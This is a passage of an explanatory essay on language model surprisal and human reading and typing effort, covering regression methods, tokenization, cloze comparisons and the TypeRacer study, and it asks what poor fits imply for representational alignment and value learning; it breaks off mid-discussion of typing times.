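# What the gap between language model surprisal and human reading effort says about representational alignment

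## Surprisal, reading effort and shared representations

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is, given the words before it. Psycholinguists use it to predict how long a reader will spend on each word, and today they mostly compute it with large language models. For some years, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. From around 2022 on, studies of more powerful models found the reverse, as Oh and Linzen report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025).

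The reversal is a nuisance for anyone who wants to model human readers. It also bears on AI safety, though less directly. If a model's expectations about words differ from a person's, the model may also represent the world differently, and if it does, it may misjudge what people value. Each step in this argument needs checking, but the terms have to be defined first.

### Next-word prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" are likely and "refrigerator" is not. In another chapter, *Large Language Models* (2026), an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

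Older language models, called n-gram models, estimated probabilities by counting. The probability of "banana" after "I purchased a" is the number of times "I purchased a banana" occurs in a large collection of text, divided by the number of times "I purchased a" occurs. A unigram model uses only the frequency of the word itself, a bigram model uses one preceding word, and a trigram model uses two. A large language model instead uses a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and it can take thousands of preceding words into account.

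Strictly speaking, these models predict tokens, which Mueller (2026), in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*, defines as a model's units of input, usually smaller than words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones tend to be split into several. In the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, for example, "undoubtedly" is one token, but the misspelling "beeaaaach" is split. The probability of a split word is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on everything before that token.

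### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Every halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A certain word has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits. In the "thanks for" example, "all" has about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6. Surprisals add where probabilities multiply, so the surprisal of a word split into three tokens is the sum of the three tokens' surprisals.

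Perplexity summarises a model's surprisal over a whole text. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, and a lower figure means better prediction. A later draft of *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a toy language with three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because each "red" has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and the "blue" 3.32, for an average of 0.92. Perplexities on real text are larger. Unigram, bigram and trigram models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* had perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 on other text from the newspaper. Average surprisal fell from 9.9 bits a word with unigrams to 6.8 with trigrams.

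Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. Even then, according to the chapter, lower perplexity does not guarantee better results in a practical task such as translation. It has turned out not to guarantee better predictions of how fast people read, either.

### Surprisal theory

The idea that surprisal governs reading effort comes from Hale's *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001). Hale used a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, each with a probability. At every word, a parsing program adds up the probabilities of all the analyses that still fit the words so far. The total drops sharply when a word rules out analyses that together were very probable. The word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the old total to the new one, and Hale proposed that reading time is proportional to it. His best-known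 example was "the horse raced past the barn fell", where readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" rules that out. With a small grammar, "fell" had a surprisal of 5.9 bits, while no earlier word had more than 1 bit.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, a paper that later work cites by its journal date of 2008, reached the same quantity from a different starting point. On Levy's account a reader holds, at every moment, a probability distribution over the complete structures that the sentence might turn out to have. Each new word forces an update, and the size of the update determines the effort. Levy measured that size by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

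D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(T) × log₂ [new(T) / old(T)], summed over all structures T

This equals surprisal because a word rules out every structure that does not contain it at that point, and the probabilities of the remaining structures all grow by the same factor so that they again sum to one. Suppose the remaining structures had a quarter of the total probability before the word. Each becomes four times as probable, so every logarithm in the sum is log₂ 4 and the result is 2 bits, which is the surprisal of a word with a probability of 1/4. The equality is exact only if the reader tracks every possible structure. Levy expected it to hold approximately if people track just a few of the most likely ones, because those few usually have most of the probability.

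In its modern form, which Cotterell (2026) gives in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, the theory is a straight line:

effort(word) = a × surprisal(word) + b

Here *a* is a positive constant, the reading time added by each bit of surprisal, and *b* is a baseline that may vary with the context. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, a 10-bit word would take 36 milliseconds longer to read than a 1-bit word in the same position. It follows that raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should save a reader as much time as raising it from 0.5 to 1, which people often find odd.

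Many studies of reading and listening support the proportional relation, and *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) lists twelve of them, but some researchers dispute it. According to *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), Hale's original claim required only that effort rise with surprisal. Smith and Levy argued in 2013 that effort follows the logarithm of a word's probability, while Brothers and Kuperberg argued in 2021 that it follows the raw probability instead.

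### Whose probabilities?

The probabilities in surprisal theory are the reader's own, and nobody can observe them directly. Researchers traditionally estimate them with the cloze task, in which people see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. The share of people who supply a given word serves as its probability. This works for predictable words, but Oh and Linzen note that one might need many millions of participants to tell apart two words that hardly anyone would produce, such as "banana" and "cassowary" after "I purchased a". Different ways of questioning people also don't yield quite the same quantity. In *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (2024), a model's raw probabilities better predicted cloze completions, while its surprisals better predicted people's ratings of how predictable a word was.

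Language models are appealing because they give a probability for every word with almost no effort, but these probabilities are only a substitute for a reader's expectations. Levy used his grammars to estimate those expectations, and he thought any model available at the time was almost certainly too simple, since people so clearly outperformed the best ones. Oh and Linzen now describe the opposite problem, that models predict the next word much better than people can.

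Suppose a language model gives a word a probability of 1/2 and a reader would have given it 1/32. The model's surprisal is 1 bit and the reader's is 5. If surprisal theory is right, the reader will slow down by the amount expected for 5 bits, and a researcher who relies on the model will record a failed prediction. A poor match between model surprisal and reading times can therefore mean that the theory is wrong or that the model's probabilities differ from the reader's, and researchers can't tell which from reading times alone. Cotterell goes further and calls the theory a tautology unless something other than reading times determines the reader's probabilities.

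### How researchers record effort

Processing difficulty, the mental effort that a word requires, also cannot be measured directly. Researchers infer it from how long people take to read the word or from brain signals.

Eye-tracking comes closest to ordinary reading. A device records where the eyes rest and for how long. One measure, gaze duration, is the time from first fixating a word to first leaving it. Another, go-past duration, runs until the eyes first move beyond the word, so it includes any time spent looking back at earlier text. Readers skip predictable words more often.

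In self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to reveal each word, and researchers measure the time between presses. In the Maze task, at each step the reader must choose which of two words continues the sentence, so nobody can press ahead without following the text.

The N400 is a brain potential that can be recorded from the scalp without the reader having to respond. It peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is unexpected. "Stamp" in "He mailed the letter without a stamp" should produce a smaller N400 than "car" in "There was nothing wrong with the car". Surprisal is one of the usual predictors of the N400's size.

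Typing times are the intervals between keystrokes while a person writes. Self-paced reading data also consist of intervals between key presses, but there each press only calls up the next word, and the interval reflects comprehension of the word already on the screen. A typist has to produce the word, so the interval can include time spent finding it, spelling it and moving the fingers.

### Representations and values

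A representation is an internal state, in a brain or a model, that stands for a word, object or situation and is used in further processing. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' representations agree. Value learning means inferring what people value from their judgements, choices or feedback, so that a system can act on it.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant that steals some candy and gets a penalty from its owner. The robot has to work out from the penalty what the owner cares about. To the owner, stealing candy resembles stealing a bicycle and has little to do with buying candy. If the robot's internal states instead group everything that involves candy together and place bicycles elsewhere, it will learn to avoid candy but not to avoid stealing bicycles. A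 robot that shared the owner's sense of which acts are alike could learn from a single penalty for a small theft to avoid larger ones too.

The usual way to measure representational alignment follows the same logic. Researchers take a set of items, measure how similar each system treats every pair as being, and check whether the two sets of similarities agree. For people, these similarities often come from ratings, while for a model, researchers can compute distances between internal states. The method also works when the two systems are built differently. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of monkeys and humans looking at pictures, with activity recorded by electrodes in the monkeys and by a brain scanner in the humans. Researchers don't know which cells in one brain correspond to which in the other, but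 they can still test whether two pictures that evoke similar activity in the monkeys also do so in the humans. They can't observe the representation directly in either species, so they compare reconstructions from measurements.

### Two inferences

The argument from reading times to human values consists of two inferences, and either could fail on its own.

The inference from mismatched surprisal to different representations is uncertain, because a model's word probabilities depend on both its internal states and the procedure that turns those states into probabilities. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that if two systems behave differently, then their representations differ, the mapping from representation to behaviour differs, or both. A model could therefore represent a sentence much as a reader does but derive sharper probabilities from it. Readers' probabilities are also inferred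 from reading times, so a poor fit may come from wrongly assuming that effort increases linearly with surprisal.

A good fit between surprisal and reading times would reveal even less about representations. Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because, in surprisal theory, the structures a reader builds affect effort only through the word probabilities that result. Two systems with the same probabilities must therefore predict the same reading times, even if they represent sentences differently. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) calls this property "representation agnosticism". Levy found it convenient because he could test the theory without deciding which grammar people use. It also lets researchers use models with no explicit grammar, as *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains.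 But it makes representations harder to infer from reading times.

Better performance also does not reliably bring closer agreement with people when researchers compare representations directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which more accurate object-recognition models often matched human judgements less well, and *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) still describes performance and agreement with people as diverging. These results are mostly about vision, so they leave open whether a language model whose surprisal fits reading times poorly also has unusual concepts.

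The other inference is that a system whose representations differ from ours will have trouble learning our values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine somebody standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that this person knows what the lane is for may conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. The observer sees the behaviour correctly but infers the wrong wish, because the two have different concepts of the street. Rane and colleagues infer that shared concepts are a precondition for shared values, and Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, extend the point to AI systems in general. Wynn and colleagues make a weaker claim, calling representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values safely. A system with alien concepts cannot learn human values properly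 if alignment is a precondition, but it may still do so, with more feedback and more mistakes, if alignment only helps.

The two inferences also have to be about the same representations, which is far from obvious. Reading times are evidence about whatever produces expectations about the next word, while the bike lane and stolen candy examples concern how a system groups situations and actions. A model might assign a surname a much higher probability than any reader would and still group one theft with another as people do. Its poor fit to reading times would then not indicate a problem with its values.

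## How surprisal is tested against reading times

Researchers test surprisal by comparing two regressions, which are formulas that predict each word's reading time from its properties. The baseline uses simple properties such as the word's length and how common it is, and the second adds surprisal. If surprisal improves the predictions, the language model's probabilities contain information about reading effort that length and frequency don't. The size of the improvement, ΔLL, is the usual measure of how well a language model's surprisal fits reading times.

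### From text to word surprisal

Researchers first run the text that people read through a language model and record each token's probability given the preceding text. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) did this for six collections of English reading data. They gave each neural model the whole text where it fitted, and moved a window along longer texts so that every prediction had at least 200 words of context.

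Reading times come one per word, so researchers then add up the token surprisals within each word.

### The two regressions

Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, follow what has become the standard procedure. They average each word's reading time over all participants and fit a baseline regression:

time(t) = β₀ + β₁ × length(t) + β₂ × frequency(t) + β₃ × position(t) + [length and frequency of words t−1 and t−2] + error

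The letter t stands for the current word, and t−1 and t−2 for the two words before it. Position is the word's place in the document. Frequency is the word's unigram surprisal, so rare words have high values. Fitting the regression finds the β values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the observed times.

The second regression has three more terms:

\+ γ₀ × surprisal(t) + γ₁ × surprisal(t−1) + γ₂ × surprisal(t−2)

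If time is in milliseconds and surprisal in bits, γ₀ is the number of milliseconds that each extra bit adds to the current word.

Neither regression predicts a time exactly. Each predicts a bell curve centred on its best guess, and the log-likelihood of a word is the logarithm of the curve's height at the time that readers actually took. ΔLL is the average difference between the two:

ΔLL = (1/N) × Σ [ln p(time | baseline and surprisal) − ln p(time | baseline)]

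N is the number of words. The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat rather than the bit.

Adding any predictor to a regression, even a column of random numbers, usually improves its fit to the training data a little. Researchers therefore compute ΔLL on held-out data. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the words into ten parts, fit both regressions on nine, score them on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for scoring. A useless predictor then gets a ΔLL of about zero, or slightly below zero if the regression has fit noise in the training data. To check whether a positive ΔLL could be due to chance, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used a permutation test. They randomly swapped the two regressions' scores many times and counted how often this produced a difference as large as the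 observed one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a baseline regression, fitted on other words, predicts a reading time of 248 milliseconds for each of three equally common six-letter words. A second regression, which includes surprisal, adds 4 milliseconds to that prediction for every bit of surprisal above 6 and subtracts 4 for every bit below. Both regressions predict a normal distribution of reading times with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds.

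| Word | Surprisal (bits) | Baseline prediction (ms) | Prediction with surprisal (ms) | Observed time (ms) | Gain in log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 1 | 248 | 228 | 236 | 0.025 |
| candle | 11 | 248 | 268 | 280 | 0.275 |
| garden | 9 | 248 | 260 | 244 | −0.075 |

When the two curves are equally wide, the gain for a word is the baseline's squared error minus the new squared error, divided by twice the squared standard deviation. For "candle" the baseline is off by 32 milliseconds and the new regression by 12, so the gain is (32² − 12²) / (2 × 40²) = 880 / 3200 = 0.275. Surprisal makes the prediction for "garden" worse. The gains for the three words average to a ΔLL of 0.075, so surprisal made a typical observed time about 8 percent more probable.

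Real values are smaller. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) reports 0.0415 nats for the Brown corpus of self-paced reading data and 0.0160 nats for the Dundee corpus of eye-tracking data, improvements of about 4 and 2 percent per word.

ΔLL values from different studies are rarely comparable. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, add up the log-likelihood gains over all data points instead of averaging them, so a larger corpus gives a larger total. They also keep each participant's reading times separate. Individual times are much noisier than averages, so surprisal can explain a smaller share of their variation. ΔLL is most useful for comparing several models on the same data with the same baseline.

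### Spillover

Readers often move on before they have finished processing a word, so a difficult word can also slow them down on the next one or two. Psychologists call this spillover. The regressions include terms for the preceding words to account for slow reading on an easy word that follows a hard one.

Wilcox and colleagues note that spillover is larger in self-paced reading than in eye-tracking. In the eye-tracking data they analysed, each bit of the previous word's surprisal added between 0 and 2 milliseconds to the reading time of the current word, and the word before that had no obvious effect. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that the Maze task reduces spillover because it records how long a person takes to pick a plausible continuation.

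Measuring the delay in words is a simplification, since the effect presumably depends on how much time has passed. Shain and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate how a word's surprisal affects reading at any later moment, such as half a second afterward. Their network also allowed effects to be nonlinear, to interact and to change over the course of the experiment, which an ordinary linear regression does not allow.

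### How the baseline changes the answer

ΔLL measures how much surprisal improves the fit to reading times over a baseline model, and researchers build their baselines differently. Kajikawa and colleagues add the surprisals of the current word and the two preceding words together, so their ΔLL reflects all three. Kuribayashi and colleagues include the preceding words' surprisals in the baseline, so their ΔLL reflects only the current word. Bu and colleagues include the reading time of the previous word in the baseline, and that time may already reflect some of the difficulty that surprisal would otherwise explain.

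Studies also disagree about how to treat skipped words. Wilcox and colleagues count a skipped word as a reading time of zero, while Kajikawa and colleagues leave it out. Since readers tend to skip predictable words, counting skips as zeros makes skipping part of the measured surprisal effect, and leaving them out excludes it.

Poor estimates of word frequency can make an effect of frequency look like an effect of surprisal. Shain (2024), in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, tried to prevent this by counting words in a 6.5-billion-word imitation of the training text of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that supplied the surprisals. By comparison, one standard source of word frequencies in psycholinguistics is based on only 18 million words.

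### How tokenization changes the answer

Adding up token surprisals to get a word's surprisal requires deciding where the word ends. GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word but not the space after it. The token "car" can therefore be the whole word or the beginning of "carpet", and its probability covers both. Suppose the model gives the token a probability of 0.010 but continues it with more letters 40 percent of the time. The probability of the word "car" is then 0.006, and its surprisal is 7.4 bits rather than 6.6. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, correct for this by including the probability of the space that follows each word.

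Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, object that this correction changes the definition of a word to solve a software problem. Eye-tracking researchers traditionally count the space before a word as part of it, and several recent corpora split each space evenly between its neighbours. Giulianelli and colleagues propose computing surprisal for strings of characters instead of tokens. To find a string's probability, they add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that produce it. There can be exponentially many, so in practice they approximate the sum. This gives a surprisal for any stretch of text, even if it doesn't line up with the tokens.

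Researchers can compute surprisal for part of a word to test which characters influence reading. In "Anne lost control and laughed", a reader who skips "control" decides to do so while looking at an earlier word, when only the first few letters of "control" are clearly visible. The surprisal of those letters should therefore predict skipping better than the surprisal of the whole word. In CELER, an English eye-tracking corpus, the surprisal of the first three characters improved predictions of skipping about twice as much as the surprisal of the whole word did.

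Results for reading times varied by corpus. In Provo and MECO, the surprisal of a word's opening characters predicted reading times about as well as the surprisal of the whole word. In a third corpus, from University College London (UCL), predictions improved when Giulianelli and colleagues included the beginning of the next word. There may be no single correct stretch of text for every measure, and a weak fit can result from computing surprisal over the wrong stretch.

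### The shape of the effect

The main alternative to surprisal theory's logarithmic relation is that reading time falls linearly with probability. Shain and colleagues trace this alternative to the idea that readers prepare for likely words and save time in proportion to the word's probability. Words with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 should then take almost the same time to read, because the reader was unprepared for either. Surprisal theory predicts a longer reading time for the less likely word, since its surprisal is 3.3 bits higher. Some researchers have proposed a third relation, in which effort rises faster than surprisal, so that very surprising words are disproportionately hard.

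Smith and Levy (2013) used an n-gram model to estimate word probabilities in English and found a logarithmic relation between a word's probability and its reading time. They estimated that each bit of surprisal adds 3.75 milliseconds, so making a word ten times less probable adds about 12 milliseconds.

By contrast, self-paced reading times in Brothers and Kuperberg's 2021 experiment fit raw probability better than surprisal. They wrote 216 sets of three sentences in which the same word was highly, moderately or hardly predictable. In one set, "glasses" followed "she has to wear", and an earlier phrase about terrible vision, a changed appearance or an adamant mother made it more or less likely. In a cloze test, people supplied the word about 91, 20 and 1 percent of the time. If reading time depends on raw probability, the step from 91 to 20 percent should slow readers almost four times as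 much as the step from 20 to 1. If it depends on surprisal, the steps are 2.2 and 4.3 bits, so the second should slow readers about twice as much as the first.

Shain and colleagues then ran a much larger test on texts not written to vary predictability. They used six datasets with more than 2.2 million reading times in total.

| Dataset | Method | Participants | Words of text | Reading times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
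| Brown | Self-paced reading | 35 | 7,188 | 136,907 |
| Dundee | Eye-tracking | 10 | 51,501 | 408,439 |
| GECO | Eye-tracking | 14 | 56,440 | 374,179 |
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 178 | 10,256 | 1,013,377 |
| Natural Stories | Maze task | 95 | 10,256 | 97,527 |
| Provo | Eye-tracking | 84 | 2,745 | 213,224 |

They compared regressions in which reading time depended on raw probability, on surprisal, or on surprisal raised to various powers from 1/2 to 2, along with one that could take any shape. On held-out data, raw probability did worst, and plain surprisal did best among the fixed shapes. The regression that could take any shape had no significant advantage over a straight line in surprisal. When they reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's own reading times with probabilities from GPT-2, the results also favoured surprisal. More recently, Buggy and colleagues repeated Brothers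 and Kuperberg's experiment with eye-tracking and found a logarithmic effect. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists only this replication under *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, and records it as a failure to reproduce the original result.

The evidence against raw probability is strong, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. Shain and colleagues found that neighbouring powers of surprisal often fitted reading times almost equally well. A slightly steeper curve fitted better for the Natural Stories self-paced data, and also when surprisals came from two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-3. But these models fitted reading times worse than GPT-2 overall, and GPT-3 may have had the experimental texts in its training data. If it did, its surprisals for unexpected words would be too low, which would make the curve look steeper because the same slowdown would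 occur over fewer bits.

### Eleven languages

Most of this evidence comes from English speakers reading English. Wilcox and colleagues repeated the test in 11 languages from five families (Dutch, English, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Turkish). Their data came from MECO, a corpus in which 29 to 54 native speakers of each language read the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles in translation. They computed the main surprisals with mGPT, a multilingual language model.

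Surprisal improved the predictions of gaze duration in every language, with a gain in log-likelihood (ΔLL) between 0.012 and 0.040. Each bit of the current word's surprisal added between 2 and 4 milliseconds, with the smallest effect in Hebrew. Nonlinear regressions did no better than linear ones in any language. Wilcox and colleagues also trained a small model for each language on about 30 million tokens, roughly what a young child hears, and its surprisals still improved the predictions in most cases, though less reliably.

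Smith and Levy's 3.75 milliseconds per bit falls within the same range, but the estimates agree less closely than they appear to. N-gram models predict text less well than neural models, so their surprisals are higher on average. One bit is therefore a smaller step on an n-gram model's scale than on a neural model's, and a figure in milliseconds per bit can be interpreted only if the reader knows which model was used.

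### How much surprisal explains

The effect of surprisal on reading times is reliable across eleven languages, but it may be small, and most of the variation in reading times has other causes. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, a word that is about a thousand times less probable takes 20 to 40 milliseconds longer to read, and gaze durations are typically around 200 milliseconds.

Word frequency is one of them, and it is hard to separate from surprisal because rare words also tend to be improbable in context. In the MECO data, Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, found a correlation of 0.57 between the two. They split surprisal into a part that frequency could account for and a part that it could not:

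context-only surprisal = surprisal − k × unigram surprisal

They chose the constant k so that the context-only version of surprisal had no correlation with frequency, then measured how much of the variation in gaze duration each predictor explained. Context seemed to matter a fair amount with ordinary surprisal, but its share was much smaller with the context-only version. In every language except Korean, that share was considerably less than the shares of frequency and length. All the predictors together explained between 25 and 45 percent of the variation in the languages other than Korean.

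Opedal and colleagues credited frequency with all the predictive power it shares with surprisal. They also tried crediting surprisal instead, and frequency still explained more in most of the languages. ΔLL avoids this choice because the baseline already includes frequency, so surprisal gets credit only for what it adds, which is one reason ΔLL values are so low.

The overlap also limits what a good fit can prove. Instead of surprisal, one can measure how strongly a word is associated with its context, by comparing its probability in context with its probability overall:

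association = log₂ [P(word | context) / P(word)] = unigram surprisal − surprisal

A word with 18 bits of unigram surprisal and 6 bits in context has an association of 12 bits with its context. Any two of these quantities determine the third, so a linear regression on frequency and surprisal makes the same predictions as one on frequency and association. Opedal and colleagues point out that every linear regression that supports surprisal theory therefore equally supports a theory in which rare words take more effort to read and associated contexts reduce that effort.

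In the simplest form of surprisal theory, word frequency should not improve predictions of reading times once the regression includes surprisal. "Cauldron" should be harder to read than "beer" after "She purchased a" because it is less probable there, and easier after "She stirred the boiling". Shain tested this on the six English datasets with surprisals from GPT-2. Some datasets provide several eye-tracking measures, so there were 11 comparisons. Frequency improved predictions beyond surprisal in 10 of them, and surprisal improved predictions beyond frequency in 9. The two effects were additive, with a significant interaction in only one comparison.

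A separate effect of frequency could mean that rare words take longer to retrieve from memory, no matter how predictable they are. It could also mean that GPT-2's probabilities differ from the reader's. Shain suggests that people forget some of the preceding text and fall back on a word's overall frequency, whereas GPT-2 has perfect access to everything in its context window.

Much of surprisal's contribution also comes from the last few words. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish readers, gave mGPT different amounts of context and controlled for word frequency and length. The standardised effect of surprisal on total fixation time was 0.073 with 20 preceding words and 0.050, about two-thirds as large, with three. When researchers compare language models by their fit to reading times, they are comparing how well the models explain the small remainder that frequency and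 length don't account for, and a good part of it depends on local context.

### Model probabilities and human guesses

Cloze probabilities usually don't predict reading times better than a language model's probabilities do, even though they come from people. Shain and colleagues compared the two on the Provo corpus, where a separate group of people had guessed every word. GPT-2 surprisals predicted all three eye-tracking measures better than cloze surprisals did, and the difference was significant for gaze duration and go-past duration.

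Nair and Oh compared GPT-2's surprisals with cloze surprisals on six measures from four English datasets. On four of the measures, GPT-2's surprisals improved predictions beyond cloze surprisals, while cloze surprisals added nothing beyond GPT-2's. Neither kind of surprisal predicted the other two measures well, both of which came from self-paced reading. Nair and Oh then looked for the reason for GPT-2's advantage.

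One explanation is that the cloze task is too coarse. Each word in these datasets has only about 40 to 90 responses, and the actual next word is often not among them. Its raw probability is then zero and its surprisal infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts. Nair and Oh used this formula:

P(word) = (number of people who gave the word + 1) / (number of responses + 200)

With 40 cloze responses, a word that nobody gave has a probability of 1/240, or a surprisal of 7.9 bits, and a word that one person gave has a surprisal of 6.9 bits. All the words that nobody gave get the same 7.9 bits, whether GPT-2 would give them a probability of one in three hundred or one in three million. The choice between cloze and model probabilities therefore matters much more if reading time follows surprisal, which depends on these differences, than if it follows raw probability, in which case only the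 likely words would count.

To test this explanation, Nair and Oh simulated the cloze task with GPT-2. For each context, they sampled as many words from the model's distribution as there were human responses, and calculated surprisal from the counts. With these estimates, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than the human responses did. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the precision of its probability estimates, and a cloze study with many more participants might predict reading times better than existing ones.

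They tested two other explanations by degrading GPT-2's probabilities. To blur distinctions between words with similar meanings, they sorted its vocabulary into 80 clusters and gave each word the total probability of its cluster, so that "couch" and "sofa" might become equally likely. To remove distinctions among rare words, they gave every token that occurs less than about ten times per million words the same small probability. Both changes made the fit to reading times worse.

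The clustering result is hard to interpret because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an average cluster contains several hundred, and most of them can't be near-synonyms. The worse fit shows that reading times depend on finer distinctions than 80 clusters allow, but not that readers expect "couch" more than "sofa". Nair and Oh leave open whether people's expectations are as finely graded as GPT-2's probabilities. They suggest experiments with sentences chosen to separate similar words or rare words, and cloze tests under time pressure, since the usual version gives people unlimited time to answer.

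## What typing times add

Typing times measure how long people take to produce words, so they could show whether a word's probability affects writing as well as reading. But the largest set of typing data comes from people copying text shown on a screen, so they had to read it too.

### What a keystroke log records

A keystroke log records each key a person presses and the time since the previous press. *The process-disruption hypothesis* distinguishes intervals within a word, before the first letter of a word and before the first letter of a sentence. By convention, researchers count an interval of more than two seconds as a pause. Because typists differ so much in speed, some translation researchers now use each person's median intervals instead, as *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research* (2026) describes.

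According to *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming*, researchers take the delay before a word's first letter to reflect finding the word and planning its keystrokes, and the delays before later letters to reflect carrying out the plan. Crump, Lai and Brosowsky, in *Instance theory predicts information theory*, analysed the typing of 346 people who copied paragraphs from a simplified English encyclopedia. The typists took an average of 229 milliseconds to type the first letter of a word and 147 milliseconds to type the second.

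Finger movements may also depend on the statistics of the text. Crump and colleagues calculated how uncertain the letter is at each position in English words of one to nine letters. This uncertainty explained 22 percent of the variation in average keystroke times. Adding whether the letter came first to the regression raised the figure to 86 percent. They propose that practice with English spelling, rather than a separate planning stage, makes some positions slower. If so, an improbable word could take longer to type simply because its letters form an unusual sequence.

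Writers also plan while they type. *Flow in mind, flow in fingers* discusses Roeser and Torrance's analysis of six datasets in which children and adults composed texts of several sentences. About half of the intervals at word and sentence boundaries lasted only about 150 milliseconds, whereas people need about a second to start typing a single noun in response to a prompt. The writers must therefore have planned many words while typing earlier ones. Roeser and Torrance conclude that an interval is short when planning keeps up with the fingers and long when planning falls behind, so it is not the sum of planning time and movement time.

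Average typing times don't distinguish small slowdowns from occasional long pauses. In *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition*, 34 percent of the intervals before a word were long when people wrote in their first language, and those averaged 536 milliseconds. In a second language, 64 percent were long. Suppose an improbable word adds 20 milliseconds to the average typing time. An ordinary regression gives the same estimate whether every typist slowed down by 20 milliseconds or one in 25 stopped for an extra half second.

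### The TypeRacer study

In *On Factors Influencing Typing Time*, Chen, Levy and Eisape (2021) tested surprisal on data from TypeRacer, a website where people compete to copy a short text as fast as possible. They randomly sampled 1,000 users who typed only in English, with up to 100 races each, and kept the 462 who had typed at least 95 different texts. This left 2.3 million typed words. They calculated each word's typing time as the sum of its keystroke times.

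The surprisals came from two small recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Both were trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The forward network predicted each word from the words to its left, and the backward network started at the end of the text and predicted each word from the words to its right. Chen and colleagues included the backward network because players can see the whole text before they start typing.

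They first fitted curves that could take any shape, and found that typing time rose roughly linearly with each kind of surprisal over the range where most words lie. They then fitted a separate linear regression for each typist and averaged the coefficients. As a check, they fitted a single regression to data from 100 randomly chosen typists.

| Predictor | Unit | Added time, 462 typists (ms) | Added time, 100 typists (ms) |
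|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | character | 148.2 | 142.9 |
| Unigram surprisal | bit | 19.2 | 25.2 |
| Surprisal from left context | bit | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Surprisal from right context | bit | 0.7 | 0.6 (not significant) |

Context reliably affects typing time, but far less than word length does. By these estimates, a six-letter word takes 889 milliseconds for its letters alone. Making the word about a thousand times less probable given its left context, an increase of 10 bits of surprisal, adds 20 milliseconds, or roughly 2 percent. Making the word rarer overall by the same factor adds 192 milliseconds.

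The regressions also included ratings of the words' meanings, the age at which people learn them and the number of other words that differ from them by one letter. Words with many of these similar words took less time to type, and words that people learn later took more. Repeating a word within a text made no significant difference to typing time, although speakers usually shorten words that they repeat.

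The figure of 2 milliseconds per bit is hard to compare with Smith and Levy's 3.75 for reading, although the two look close, because they come from different language models and different tasks. The networks in the TypeRacer study may also have estimated probabilities poorly, since they were trained on a small amount of encyclopedia text and the website's texts include song lyrics. Noisy estimates tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. Chen and colleagues reported coefficients rather than ΔLL, which rules out a direct comparison with the ΔLL values from reading studies.

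### Typists who have already read the text

TypeRacer gives players up to 12 seconds to read the text before a race. The average text has 50 words, so a person who reads 250 words a minute would have just enough time to finish it. For someone who remembered the text perfectly, every word would have a probability of 1, and surprisal computed from the preceding words should have no effect on typing times.

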